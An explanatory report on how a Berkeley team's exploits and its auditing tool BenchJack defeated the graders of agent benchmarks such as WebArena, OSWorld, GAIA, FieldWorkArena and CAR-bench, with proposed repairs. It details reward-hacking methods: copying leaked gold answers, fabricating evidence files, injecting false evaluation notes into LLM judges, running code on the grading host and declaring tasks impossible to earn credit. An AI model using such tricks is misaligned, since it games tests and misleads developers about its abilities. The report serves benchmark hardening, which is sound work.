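The exploits on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench made the grader accept false test results. On WebArena, the agent submits a copied answer, and the grader correctly matches it to the gold answer. Moving the grader to a separate container, as Terminal-Bench later did, would not help if the browser could still open the answers. WebArena needed to keep the answers off the browser's machine or stop the browser from opening local files.

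hrbrmstr attributes the April score of about 100% to this leak. In May, Wang and colleagues reported that their exploit passed all 812 tasks.

### Did the May exploit follow the team's rules?

The WebArena exploit used a different method for each kind of grading, and some of these methods don't seem to fall within the May audit's limit on what a model could see and do.

| How WebArena grades the task | What the exploit does | Could a real agent do this? |
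|---|---|---|
| Code compares text | Submits the gold answer from the file | Yes |
| Code compares the final address | Opens the correct address from the file | Yes |
| An LLM judge reads the answer | The stand-in model answers the judge's call itself | Not ordinarily |
| Code inspects a page's content | A substitute website returns the required content | Apparently not |

All of this assumes the agent can find the task file. The stand-in already has the file's full location, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how a model would learn it. A capable model might be able to guess or search for it.

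The departure from the rules is clearest on tasks with an LLM judge. WebArena's harness contacts the agent's model and the judge through the same connection setting, so the stand-in for the agent's model also received the judge's calls and replied that the answer was correct. A real agent can try to persuade the judge through its answer, a weakness CAR-bench shares, but it normally can't write the verdict.

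A company could cause this by accident if it connected the harness to its own model and forgot that the judge used the same setting. The model would then grade its own answers. But the team's rules exclude such mistakes, so this possibility does not make the result valid.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many tasks use the judge, but they count 335 that use only text matching. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that adopts WebArena's grading, describes the judge as one of three forms of text matching. If the judge is never combined with an address or page check, it can affect at most those 335 tasks, or 41% of the benchmark. The true number is probably lower, since many of the 335 must use ordinary text matching, but the tasks that use the judge should include most or all of the 36 impossible ones.

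The exploit may not have needed to impersonate the judge. The judge decides whether an answer means the same as the gold answer, and the agent could have submitted the gold answer word for word. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 was almost perfect at this task, so it would presumably have accepted an exact copy. The agent could therefore probably have passed most of the judge-scored tasks with the leaked answers alone. Wang and colleagues could have confirmed this by running the exploit with a real judge, but they do not report doing so.

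The page-content tasks are a more serious problem for the figure of 812. Wang and colleagues mention only briefly that a substitute website returned the content needed to pass. An agent that controls a browser can't normally replace one of the benchmark's websites, so this too seems to break the rules. The answer file doesn't offer an easy alternative either. In the New York task, it reveals which words the post must contain, but the agent still has to publish the post, which is most of the task.

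Without the judge-scored tasks, the exploit would still have passed at least 477 tasks, or 59%, assuming again that the judge is never combined with another kind of check. But those 477 include the page-content tasks, which Wang and colleagues do not count separately. The result is solid for tasks that code grades by text or address alone, where the agent needs only the leaked file and its normal browser actions. We can't calculate a hack rate for the whole benchmark under the team's rules from the published figures.

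### A list of guesses can pass as an answer

Even if an agent couldn't open the answer files, it could exploit WebArena's loose text matching. Wang and colleagues list this as one of the benchmark's two major flaws. The exploit that passed all 812 tasks didn't need it, because it could submit the gold answers.

The loose check passes any answer that contains the expected text, whatever else the answer includes. Suppose the task is to count the reviews of a kettle that mention a broken handle, and the gold answer is 6. The table compares the loose check with exact matching and with a check that also rejects any answer containing a second number.

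| Agent's answer | Contains 6 | Is exactly 6 | Contains 6 and no other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6 reviews mention it | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 6 of the 40 reviews mention it | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Certainly not 6 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The loose check passes all three correct answers, but also the list and the denial. Exact matching rejects every wrong answer, along with two correct ones. The penalty for extra numbers rejects the list and is less strict about full sentences than exact matching, but it also rejects a correct answer that mentions the total, and it still passes the denial.

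The advantage of listing guesses is easy to calculate. If an agent knows only that the answer is one of k equally likely numbers, a single guess passes with probability 1/k. A list of m different numbers passes the loose check with probability m/k, which reaches 100% when the list includes every possibility. A grader could remove this advantage by dividing the credit for a correct list by its length. The expected score would then be

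(m/k) × (1/m) = 1/k

however many numbers the agent listed. WebArena gives no partial credit, so the simpler remedy is to fail any answer that offers more than one candidate.

Lists work best when there are few possible answers, as with small counts and yes-or-no questions, and are useless when the task is to find a customer's email address. A list would therefore not pass all 335 tasks that rely on text matching alone, but one fixed list of numbers and stock replies still passed 52 tasks after the team repaired the harness.

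It is also unclear how many tasks use the loose check in practice. Wang and colleagues write that even WebArena's exact matching often accepts an answer that only contains the right text. But Zhou and colleagues' definition and the description in *WebChoreArena* both require the whole answer to match. If Wang and colleagues are right about the code, lists affect more tasks than the benchmark's design suggests.

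Zhu, Jin and colleagues had pointed out the weakness in July 2025, long before the April report. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they noted that WebArena's text matching ignored irrelevant additions. They also found that the judge accepted an empty reply on tasks marked "N/A". If it did so on all 36 such tasks, an agent that never answered would score 4.4%. They estimated that WebArena's grading faults inflated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. That is far less than the Berkeley exploit achieved, but they were not trying to pass every task, and their estimate did not involve the leaked answers.

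### Stricter matching and its costs

Wang and colleagues recommend exact or nearly exact matching for short answers, but WebArena's graders already fail some good work because of its formatting. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviewed every failed attempt on a version of the benchmark and changed the verdict if the agent had clearly done the task but the text check was too strict. It did not check for undeserved passes in the same way, so its corrections could only raise scores.

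Graders can avoid many of these errors by converting answers to a standard form before comparing them. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, ignores capitalisation, spacing and punctuation, and its number check treats "thirteen" as 13. It also matches whole words, so that "10" does not count as present in "100". Its graders can fail an answer that contains specified unwanted text, which penalises extra content, but only the additions that the task's designers thought to exclude.

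*WebArena Verified*, a revised version of the benchmark, goes further. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, replaced the loose text matching and removed the LLM judge. Agents have to return their answers in labelled fields, and the grader converts these answers to a standard form and compares them exactly with the expected ones. For example, "Jan" and "January" count as the same month, according to *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide from the software company ServiceNow. The revised tasks can also tell the agent what format to use, as ServiceNow's *Removing LLM Based Evaluation* explains, which makes it fairer to fail an answer in the wrong form.

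ServiceNow's procedure for running an agent also exports only the parts of a task that the agent needs, such as the instruction and the starting address. This keeps the answers out of the agent's task file, but the complete files must still be stored where its browser can't open them.

*Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-using agent, instead used more LLM judges. Five read each answer and decided by majority vote. The developers wanted to stop rewarding answers that merely contained the right text, while allowing harmless differences in wording. Judges can probably handle the denial in the kettle example better than a text check can, but all five were the same model, GPT-4.1, so an answer that misled one might well mislead the others.

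Researchers still use the original graders. *Secure-CUA* ran 400 WebArena tasks in 2026 without changing how they were graded. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) took its task wording from *WebArena Verified* but kept the old checks for text and page content. *WebArena Verified* confirms many changes to a website by looking for particular requests from the browser. Baya, the system in the 2026 study that kept the old checks, can create a forum post without sending the expected request, so the new grader would have failed it even though the post was there.

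## OSWorld: checking a desktop the agent controls

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use an ordinary desktop computer, and grades it by the state it leaves the computer in. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. The tasks use programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and the email program Thunderbird, and 101 tasks involve more than one program. One task asks the agent to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. Most tasks would take a person only a few minutes, according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark.

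### What the grader collects

The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It sees the screen through screenshots, a text description or both, and controls the mouse and keyboard. The harness runs outside the virtual machine, on a computer called the host. Each task's configuration file specifies how the harness should prepare the virtual machine, what to collect from it afterwards and how to check the result.

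A run ends when the agent declares the task finished, declares it impossible or reaches the step limit. The harness then saves any open files it needs, copies the relevant files and settings to the host, and downloads a gold file from the internet if the task has one. Finally, it runs one of OSWorld's 134 checking functions. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the harness fetches the browser's cookies and checks whether any from Amazon remain. The agent gets 1 for success, 0 for failure, or sometimes a fraction for partial success.

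This design avoids the main weakness of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, where the tests ran in the agent's own container. OSWorld's checking functions run on the host, where the agent should not be able to access them. But the files and settings they check come from a virtual machine that the agent has controlled throughout. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines partly to stop agents from doing lasting damage to the host. Virtual machines do that well, but they can't guarantee that the agent produced a file by doing the task.

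Xie and colleagues tested their graders by having two people other than its writer attempt each task, and the team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. However, these were honest attempts, and the team left further red teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the graders) to future work.

### The April result of 73%

The Berkeley exploit scored 73% on OSWorld in April, the lowest of its eight results. That was still slightly above the 72.36% that Xie and colleagues measured for computer science students who had not seen the tasks before.

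Secondary reports attribute the score largely to gold files that anyone could download. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked* reports that OSWorld's task data listed the files' public addresses on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Machine Herald's AI-written article *Berkeley Researchers Hit Perfect Scores on Eight Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the exploit downloaded the files and changed the virtual machine's state directly. An agent could therefore put a gold file where the grader expected to find its work, and the grader would compare the file with a copy of itself.

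OSWorld's developers announced in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that they had moved the gold files from Google Drive to Hugging Face because Google Drive blocked downloads when demand was high. Public files make it easy for other researchers to run the benchmark, but OSWorld's virtual machines have internet access, so the agent can download the same files as the harness. Epoch AI mentions this possibility in a footnote and adds that it knew of no model that had cheated this way.

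The exploit may have stopped at 73% simply because many tasks require a changed setting or a particular web page, and so have no gold file to copy. The secondary reports give two other explanations, neither of them convincing. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked* attributes the limit to the partial isolation of the virtual machine, but isolation does not stop an agent from placing a file inside its own virtual machine. Halfbuilt, a blog, attributes it to downloads that occasionally failed, but occasional network trouble would hardly account for 100 missed tasks.

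### The three faults behind the May result

In May, Wang and colleagues reported that BenchJack's exploit passed all 369 tasks. It combined three faults of very different reach:

| Fault | Tasks with the fault | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The harness treats text from the virtual machine as instructions | 1 | 0.3% |
| The grader relies on evidence the agent can fabricate | About 300 | About 81% |
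| The grader gives credit for declaring failure | 30 | 8% |

The first fault is in a task that checks a desktop setting. The harness fetches the setting as text and runs it as program code, when it should only read it. The grader is protected from the agent by running on the host, outside the virtual machine, but an agent that controls the setting can use this fault to run its own code on the host. According to Wang and colleagues, it could then overwrite the score of every remaining task.

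The agent can exploit the second fault from inside the virtual machine. In about 300 tasks, the grader bases the score on files or program output that the agent can produce without doing the work. The agent might create a file with only the features that the grader checks, or make a program output a setting that the machine does not have.

To do this, an agent has to know what the grader will check. The instruction often includes a file name but rarely specifies which features of the file count. BenchJack could read the grading code, an approach Wang and colleagues call "clairvoyant". In an ordinary run, a model would have to guess or find the public code online, so it might manage far fewer than 300.

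Wang and colleagues do not give a breakdown, but if the second and third faults affect separate tasks, they cover about 330 of the 369, or 89%. The remaining 40 or so would depend on the first fault, so the exploit would probably still have scored close to 90% on a harness without it.

### Giving up on every task scores 8%

Thirty of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible. Xie and colleagues included them because real users ask for features that a program has dropped or never had, and a good assistant should recognise this. The correct response is to declare the task infeasible. According to *AnyAct* (2026), which uses 198 of OSWorld's tasks, the grader for these tasks gives a score of 1 if the agent's last action is to declare failure and 0 otherwise. It does not require a reason or check whether the agent has looked at the program.

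An agent that gives up on every task as soon as it starts will therefore score

30 / 369 = 8.1%

This score is low by current standards, but it was respectable when the benchmark came out. Of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested, 21 scored below 8.1%, and the best reached 12.24%. Giving up also scores higher on some programs than on others. In the set used by *AnyAct*, 10 of the 26 GIMP tasks are infeasible, so giving up every time would score 38% on image editing.

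Better agents can benefit too. A wrong answer and a mistaken surrender both score zero, so an agent that is stuck loses nothing by declaring the task impossible. Suppose an agent solves a share s of the 339 feasible tasks and declares failure on all the others. Its score is

(339s + 30) / 369

With s at 60%, this comes to 63%. An agent with the same ability that always claimed to have finished would score 55%. The 8-point difference could come from skill in recognising impossible requests or from a habit of giving up when stuck, and the score alone doesn't show which. Reporting the infeasible tasks separately, along with how often the agent gave up on feasible ones, would make this clear. This fault was also the only one the exploit still used after the team's first repairs.

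The grader can also fail agents that complete a task. XLANG Lab found that agents could complete some supposedly impossible tasks in ways that the designers had not considered. One task was to change the background in the code editor VS Code, which an add-on made possible. The grader would have failed an agent that found the add-on and passed one that gave up immediately. XLANG Lab has since narrowed some instructions, for instance by telling the agent to use only built-in features.

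### When producing the evidence is the task

Forged results are easy to tell from real ones on SWE-bench because the bug is still there. This is harder on OSWorld, where some tasks only require the agent to produce a file or change a setting. If a user wants an add-on installed, an agent that installs it with a typed command has done the job, even if the task's designer expected it to use the menus.

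OSWorld deliberately allows such shortcuts. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and that in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short programs. In one of these, the agent has to fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value from the cell above, which takes a few lines of code and no use of the spreadsheet program's menus. A score earned this way is weaker evidence of an agent's skill with a mouse, but the agent has still completed the task correctly.

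To separate these cases, it helps to ask whether the user now has what they asked for and whether the agent's method would also work on another user's files.

| What the agent does | Does the user have what they asked for? | Would the method work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Installs an add-on with a typed command | Yes | Yes |
| Fills the blank cells with a short program | Yes | Yes |
| Zooms a spreadsheet out from 260% to an unreadable 10% | No | No |
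| Downloads the finished spreadsheet from the benchmark's files | Yes | No |
| Creates a file with only the features the grader checks | No | No |

The grader could pass all five. The zoom example comes from Epoch AI, which found that the check only required the zoom level to go down. The agent in that example may have made an honest mistake, while the agent in the last row fabricated its evidence.

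The downloaded spreadsheet is the most awkward case, because the final state is exactly what the user wanted. But the result is worthless as a measure of the agent's ability, since nobody outside a benchmark has a finished copy of their spreadsheet waiting online. Inspecting the final file more closely would not help, because the gold file passes any check that a correct answer would pass.

An agent that copies the gold file may even pass a task that a correct answer would fail. In one task, the agent has to calculate a price from a table and save it in a text file. The gold answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. If Epoch AI is right, an agent that does the calculation correctly will fail. Benchmark designers could use such errors to detect copying by planting a few wrong gold answers and leaving those tasks out of the score. An agent that reproduced the errors would almost certainly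 have copied them.

Another approach is to grade the agent's steps as well as the result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends two separate scores, one for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and one for whether a reasonable user would consider it done. The stated aim is fairness to agents that work well but meet an obstacle, such as a page that requires a login. Separate scores could also expose a copied file, which would score well on the result and badly on the steps. Graders would also have to decide which shortcuts are acceptable, a judgement that OSWorld avoids by checking only the final state.

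OSWorld's successor still grades the final state but checks it in more detail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes longer tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, and LLM judges contribute 11.53% of the total score. Fabricating evidence for 27 checkpoints could take as much effort as doing the task. But a copied gold file would satisfy many of them at once, so the agent still must not have access to such files.

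These cases also make it harder to assess the Berkeley team's claim to have solved no tasks. If a task only asks the agent to change one setting, the easiest way to satisfy the grader may be to do the task. Wang and colleagues say their roughly 300 fabrications avoid the underlying work, but they do not list them. Some could be closer to solutions than to forgeries, so the claim is less well supported for OSWorld than for SWE-bench.

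### From 73% to 100%

A hack rate records what one exploit achieved, so it sets a minimum for how exposed a benchmark is. The higher figure in May does not mean that OSWorld became less secure in a month, because April's 73% had underestimated its exposure. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked* took the 73% as evidence that the virtual machine's isolation was working, but the May exploit passed every task despite that isolation.

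The two exploits also used different methods. The May ban on downloads would rule out the copied gold files reported in April. The May exploit scored higher under stricter rules, by fabricating evidence instead of downloading it. The extra 27 points could come from the fault that lets an agent run instructions on the host, which alone could change every remaining score, but Machine Herald lists the same fault among the April methods. If the April exploit did use it, the team can't have taken full advantage of it, or the score should have been much closer to 100%.

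We can't tell from either figure how much of a published score is genuine. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings from August, lists the top agent at 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Both scores are higher than the April exploit's 73%, but that doesn't show the agents earned them, because a cheating agent would have no reason to stop at 73%. Records of what the agents did would be better evidence. XLANG Lab runs the agents on its verified leaderboard itself and has promised to publish such records. Outsiders could then check them for downloaded gold files or agents that gave up for no apparent reason.

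## GAIA, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench: public answers, a missing check and a persuadable judge

The Berkeley team's May audit left out GAIA, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, so most of what we know about the April exploits on them is second-hand. The fullest account is *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked*, published by the newsletter learnagentic. The benchmarks' own papers and websites confirm parts of that account and cast doubt on others. According to the newsletter, the agent could exploit all three benchmarks just by sending the right text, without replacing a program or forging a test log, and FieldWorkArena accepted almost any text.

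### Which GAIA answers are public

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues introduced it in *GAIA* (2023), with 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Others come with a spreadsheet, a picture or a recording. In 2023 people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%.

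Every GAIA question has a single short answer, such as a number or a few words. The grader is ordinary code that converts the agent's answer to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Entrants run their agents on their own computers and submit the answers, so there is no shared container for an agent to tamper with. But comparing the answers doesn't show how the entrant got them.

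Mialon and colleagues released the answers to 166 questions for developers and withheld the other 300 for a leaderboard. Later papers give slightly different numbers. *SCOPE* (2025), which tests a method for improving agents' prompts, counts 165 validation questions with public answers and 301 test questions without them. The Berkeley agent looked up the answers to those 165 validation questions. The designers had published them deliberately, although learnagentic refers to a "leak".

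According to learnagentic, the leaderboard rejects perfect scores, and the agent got around this rule by deliberately missing one question at each of the three levels. That left it with 162 of 165, or 98.2%.

A submitted score on the validation set is therefore only as trustworthy as the person who submits it. Researchers still use this set because they can grade it themselves. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 23 evaluations on the 165 questions, with a top score of 64.8%. Its researchers ran the agents, so no entrant could submit a downloaded list of answers. But an agent could still find the answers while searching the web, or a model could have seen them in training.

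The April result does not carry over to the test set, because there is no public answer file to look up. GAIA's official server ranks validation and test scores separately, so the two can be compared. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports that its agent, Omne, scored 46.06% on validation and 40.53% on the test set. A difference in difficulty could easily explain that 5.5-point gap, but a drop from 98% to 40% would need another explanation.

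Even when the answers are secret, a correct submission doesn't prove that an agent did the work. Mialon and colleagues found that people needed about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the hardest, so one person could answer all 300 test questions in 30 to 85 hours and submit the results as an agent's. Mialon and colleagues mention the possibility of checking an agent's reasoning trace, the record of its steps, which would make this fraud harder.

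### Does GAIA's lenient matching matter?

learnagentic also reports a second weakness in GAIA. Before comparing two answers, the grader removes spaces and punctuation and ignores capital letters. It would accept "Dr. Martin Luther King Jr." with a full stop after every letter.

This is a minor fault, because an agent still has to supply every letter of the answer in the right order. learnagentic claims that "Mr. King d." would match too, but that can't be right by its own description, since the letters are different. The grader could confuse a few pairs such as "resign" and "re-sign", but an agent that doesn't know the answers gains almost nothing from this. Stricter matching would not have stopped the Berkeley agent, because it had the exact answers.

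### FieldWorkArena: full marks for any reply

FieldWorkArena tests agents on images, videos and documents from factories, warehouses and shops. The benchmark is a joint project of Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University, and its paper, *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025), describes 886 tasks, four fewer than in the April report. In one task, the agent has to say whether anyone in a picture is missing a safety vest. In another, it has to say how often a moving forklift came within two metres of a worker.

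According to learnagentic, the validation routine gave a task full marks if the last message in the chat came from the agent, whatever the message contained. The code included a function for comparing answers with the gold answers, but the routine never used it. For 71 tasks that required a structured reply, the routine also checked the format, but it accepted a correctly formatted reply with nothing in it. The Berkeley agent sent the same empty reply to all 890 tasks and scored 100%.

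If the routine had produced FieldWorkArena's published scores, every agent that replied would have scored 100%, but the five models that Takahashi and colleagues tested scored between 35% and 52%. Their paper describes a separate program that compares the log of a finished run with the gold answers. In March 2026, the public instructions in Fujitsu Research's *FieldWorkArena* repository did not include that program and directed users to email their results to the company.

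The faulty routine may therefore have been a placeholder that ended each task, while Fujitsu did the real grading itself. If so, the April score of 100% came from the public software, and Fujitsu might have scored the same empty replies near zero. The fault was still worth reporting, because anyone who trusted the software's output would have been badly misled.

### The empty-answer test

In their checklist for benchmark designers, Wang and colleagues recommend a simple test that would have revealed the fault. Designers run an agent that gives an empty response to every task, and any task on which it scores above zero needs attention. The test requires no language model, and it would have flagged every task in FieldWorkArena. Wang and colleagues also tell designers to make sure that the harness calls its validation functions. Failing to do this is the mistake that learnagentic describes.

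The result depends on what "empty" means. The table shows the scores the routine should have given four simple test agents, if learnagentic describes it correctly.

| What the test agent sends | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 of 890 | 0% |
| A blank message | 819 of 890 | 92% |
| A correctly formatted reply with no content | 890 of 890 | 100% |
| A correctly formatted wrong answer | 890 of 890 | 100% |

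learnagentic recommends the test too, but defines the test agent as one that takes no actions. That agent would have scored zero, and FieldWorkArena would have appeared sound. Designers should therefore try several kinds of empty reply. They should also submit wrong answers, because a grader might reject blanks and accept everything else.

The empty-answer test can't find every fault. An empty answer fails on GAIA, even though the correct answers can be downloaded. It should also fail on CAR-bench, where the judge's instructions treat failing to mention a missing function as an error. But an agent can still get a passing score by arguing with the judge, even if the judge follows that instruction.

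### CAR-bench: the simulated driver as judge

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests a voice assistant in a car. The agent has 58 tools and 19 policies, and a second language model plays the driver. The April exploit passed all the hallucination tasks, in which the agent lacks something it needs. For example, the driver may ask the agent to open the sunroof when the policies require it to open the sunshade first and the sunshade tool is missing. The agent should admit that it can't do this. GPT-5 passed 74% of these tasks on a single attempt and 60% on every one of three attempts.

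Each task has several checks, which all have to succeed. If r₁ to rₙ are the results of the checks, each either 0 or 1, the task's score is

r = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Ordinary tasks have six checks, and code compares the car's final settings with the correct ones. Hallucination tasks are impossible to complete, so they have no correct settings to compare. Kirmayr and colleagues keep only three checks for them: whether the tool calls were valid, whether the agent followed the policies, and whether the simulated driver decided that the agent had admitted the limitation. According to the CAR-bench website, the policy check doesn't apply to these tasks either. An agent that calls no tools can't make an invalid call, so by the website's account, the simulated driver alone decides whether that agent passes.

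This judge is unusually exposed to persuasion because it exchanges messages with the agent throughout the task, while most LLM judges read an answer after the agent has finished. It is given the name of the missing function and records a verdict that is hidden from the agent. It has no access to the agent's tool calls, so its verdict depends on the agent's messages.

learnagentic reports that the harness inserted the agent's text directly into a judge's prompt. The Berkeley agent added a false evaluation note, which claimed that the assistant had followed all the policies, and the judge repeated the claim. This would explain how to pass a policy check, but the website says that hallucination tasks don't have one. The note may have persuaded the simulated driver as well, or the team may have tested a version with different checks. The available accounts don't settle this.

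An agent might not even need to persuade the judge. It could refuse every request on the grounds that it lacks the necessary function, which is roughly the correct response to every hallucination task. The simulated driver is supposed to look for an admission about the specific missing part, so a vague refusal might not always pass. If it did, the agent would score 100% on these tasks and zero on the other two types, which require it to do something. CAR-bench's overall score is the average of the three:

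(0 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 33%

In Kirmayr and colleagues' results, that would put an agent that never helps anyone slightly ahead of Qwen3-32B (31%) and far behind the best model (58%). A perfect score on the hallucination tasks alone is therefore weak evidence about the whole benchmark, and learnagentic gives no exploit score for the other tasks.

Kirmayr and colleagues checked GPT-5's failures by hand for mistakes by the simulated driver and found 22 in 450 attempts at hallucination tasks. Because they checked only failures, they could not have found cases where an agent talked the driver into an undeserved pass.

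### Why a judge can mistake an answer for an instruction

A harness that uses an LLM judge usually puts the grading rules and the agent's answer in one prompt. A person can easily tell which text came from the benchmark and which from the agent, but a language model has to infer this from the text, and it has been trained to follow instructions it finds there. If an answer contains a sentence that sounds like another grading rule, the judge may apply it. Code that compares two strings can't make this mistake because it doesn't interpret the answer.

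Wang and colleagues describe the same fault in WebArena, which puts the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins or ends. One verdict decides the whole task, so one successful manipulation earns full credit. Still, they rate this class of flaw among the less severe in their audit.

Agents can also influence a judge without giving it instructions. According to *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (2025), LLM judges are known to favour text that is predictable to a language model, prefer their own answers, and let one judgement affect the next. An honest agent could benefit from any of these biases by accident.

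### Separation and rule-based checks

To separate the answer from the grading rules, Wang and colleagues recommend putting clear markers around the agent's text and removing anything that resembles an instruction. Markers help the judge distinguish the answer from the rules, but it still has to read the answer, and instructions there can still influence it. Removing instructions can also damage honest work. If a task requires an email asking a colleague to do something, a filter might delete the request.

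Judges are especially hard to protect. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested defences against prompt injection, the general name for hiding instructions in text that a model has to process. They found that defences were least effective when the injected task resembled the model's real one. Something has clearly gone wrong if a model that is supposed to summarise a document starts sending emails, but a judge manipulated by an answer still returns a verdict, as expected.

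One way to detect manipulation is to grade the same answer again with a false gold answer. An honest answer should then fail. If an answer passes both times, the judge is probably responding to something other than correctness. CAR-bench has no gold answer, but its designers could give a judge the finished conversation and tell it that a different function was missing. An agent that had specifically admitted it could not open the sunshade should then fail, while a vague refusal or a false evaluation note might pass again.

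Rule-based checks are immune to persuasion, but they only work for things that code can measure. CAR-bench checks 12 of its 19 policies with code and leaves the other seven to an LLM judge. Code can check whether the fog lights and high beams are on together, but it is much harder to check with code whether the agent properly warned the driver that opening the windows with the air conditioning on wastes energy.

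Rules can still limit the damage when a judge is wrong. Because CAR-bench multiplies its checks, a persuaded judge can't rescue an agent that has left the car in the wrong state on an ordinary task. FieldWorkArena's separate grading program averages its checks for numerical answers:

S = 0.5 × judge's score + 0.5 × numerical score

Suppose the correct distance is 2 metres and the agent answers 10. The numerical score is zero, so if the judge wrongly accepts the answer, the total is only 0.5. This limit is useful because Takahashi and colleagues admit that their judge "frequently misjudges incorrect answers as being correct". But half marks is still generous for an answer five times too large, and multiplying the two scores would have given zero.

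### What the maintainers have changed

The three benchmarks need different repairs:

| Benchmark | What it needs | Would an empty answer reveal the fault? | Relevant measures by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers that entrants can't look up | No | Withheld test answers since 2023 |
| FieldWorkArena | A grader that reads the answer | Yes | A public scoring script since April 2026 |
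| CAR-bench | A judge that resists influence | No | Hidden tasks and a rule against exploiting the evaluator in a 2026 competition |

Each of these repairs fixes a different flaw. Hiding FieldWorkArena's gold answers would not have helped, because its scoring routine never used them. Better judges would not help GAIA, because its grader correctly accepts right answers, including those an agent has copied.

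None of the three teams seems to have replied publicly to the April report. Fujitsu Research added its scoring script on 22 April, within two weeks of the report, so users can now compare their results with the gold answers themselves. The update doesn't mention the Berkeley team. It may have been a response to the report, but a conference had accepted the FieldWorkArena paper on 1 April, which would be reason enough to publish the script. In July 2026, the list of updates on Fujitsu's *FieldWorkArena* page still ended in August 2025.

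CAR-bench's organisers held a competition in July with hidden tasks and one submission per team in each of two rounds. The submission limit leaves little room for trial and error on the hidden tasks, but entrants could practise on 125 public tasks first. Under the CAR-bench guide, entrants must not exploit "evaluator internals". The evaluator exchanges messages with the agent but runs the simulated driver and the scoring separately, which protects the scoring files. However, the agent still sends its messages to the model that judges it.

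## What the flaws have in common across benchmarks

GAIA, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench need different repairs, but their flaws belong to classes that recur on other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues define eight such classes in the May paper, based on cases of reward hacking that others had reported. The classes concern what the agent can reach while it works, how the grader handles its answer, and where the reported result comes from.

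| Part of the benchmark | Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment access | No isolation between agent and grader | Terminal-Bench ran its tests in the container the agent had controlled |
| Environment access | Reachable answers | WebArena's browser could open the files with the gold answers |
| Environment access | Excessive permissions | Terminal-Bench gave the agent administrator rights on most tasks |
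| Grading | Agent text executed by the grader | OSWorld's grader ran a desktop setting as program code |
| Grading | Judges open to influence | CAR-bench's judge repeated a false note from the agent |
| Grading | Weak matching | WebArena accepted a list of guesses that included the right number |
| Grading | Gaps in scoring logic | FieldWorkArena's validation routine never compared the answer with the gold answer |
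| Result reporting | Trust in output the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified accepted a test log that the agent's patch could falsify |

A benchmark can have faults in environment access, grading or result reporting, and repairing one of these parts does not protect the others. Faults in environment access give the agent something it doesn't need for the task, such as the gold answers or control of the machine that runs the tests. Grading faults can remain even if the agent is properly isolated, because the grader mishandles the agent's real answer. If the fault is in result reporting, the agent can change the log or file that determines the verdict, however good the tests are.

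Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves. Internet access does no harm if nothing useful is online, and administrator rights help an agent little if the grader runs on another machine. Wang and colleagues therefore rate a permission by what it lets an agent do when combined with other flaws.

According to AI Beat (2026), the April report listed seven patterns. They match the May classes, except that excessive permissions are missing. But the April exploit on Terminal-Bench already replaced system programs, which requires administrator rights. The team seems to have added a name for a condition it had already exploited.

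Wang and colleagues confirmed that the eight classes cover every incident they reviewed, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete because they derived the classes from those incidents. Their audit of ten benchmarks is also weak evidence, since they instructed their tool to look for these eight classes and it would probably have missed a ninth. They acknowledge that the list may not cover new kinds of evaluation.

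### How BenchJack works

Anyone checking benchmarks by hand has to start again with every new benchmark and every revision. BenchJack automates the checking with a coding agent, an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code for the May audit.

The coding agent first searches the harness for the program that starts an evaluation, the functions that compute the score, the task files and any LLM judge. It then marks every point where something the tested agent controls reaches the grader, since each could be a way to influence the score. It also lists all the tasks so that it can later record which ones a flaw affects.

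Next, it searches the code for each of the eight classes and marks each flaw as present, absent or uncertain. For each finding, it cites the relevant code and rates its severity from low to critical. Conventional scanning programs help with some classes. They can quickly find a grader that runs text as code, because only a few commands do that, but they are poor at finding gaps in scoring logic or judges that an agent could manipulate.

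Finally, the coding agent writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark. Wang and colleagues included this stage because scores are much easier to verify than findings. Two experts might disagree about whether a piece of code looks dangerous, but they would have little to dispute if a stand-in with prepared responses scored 100%.

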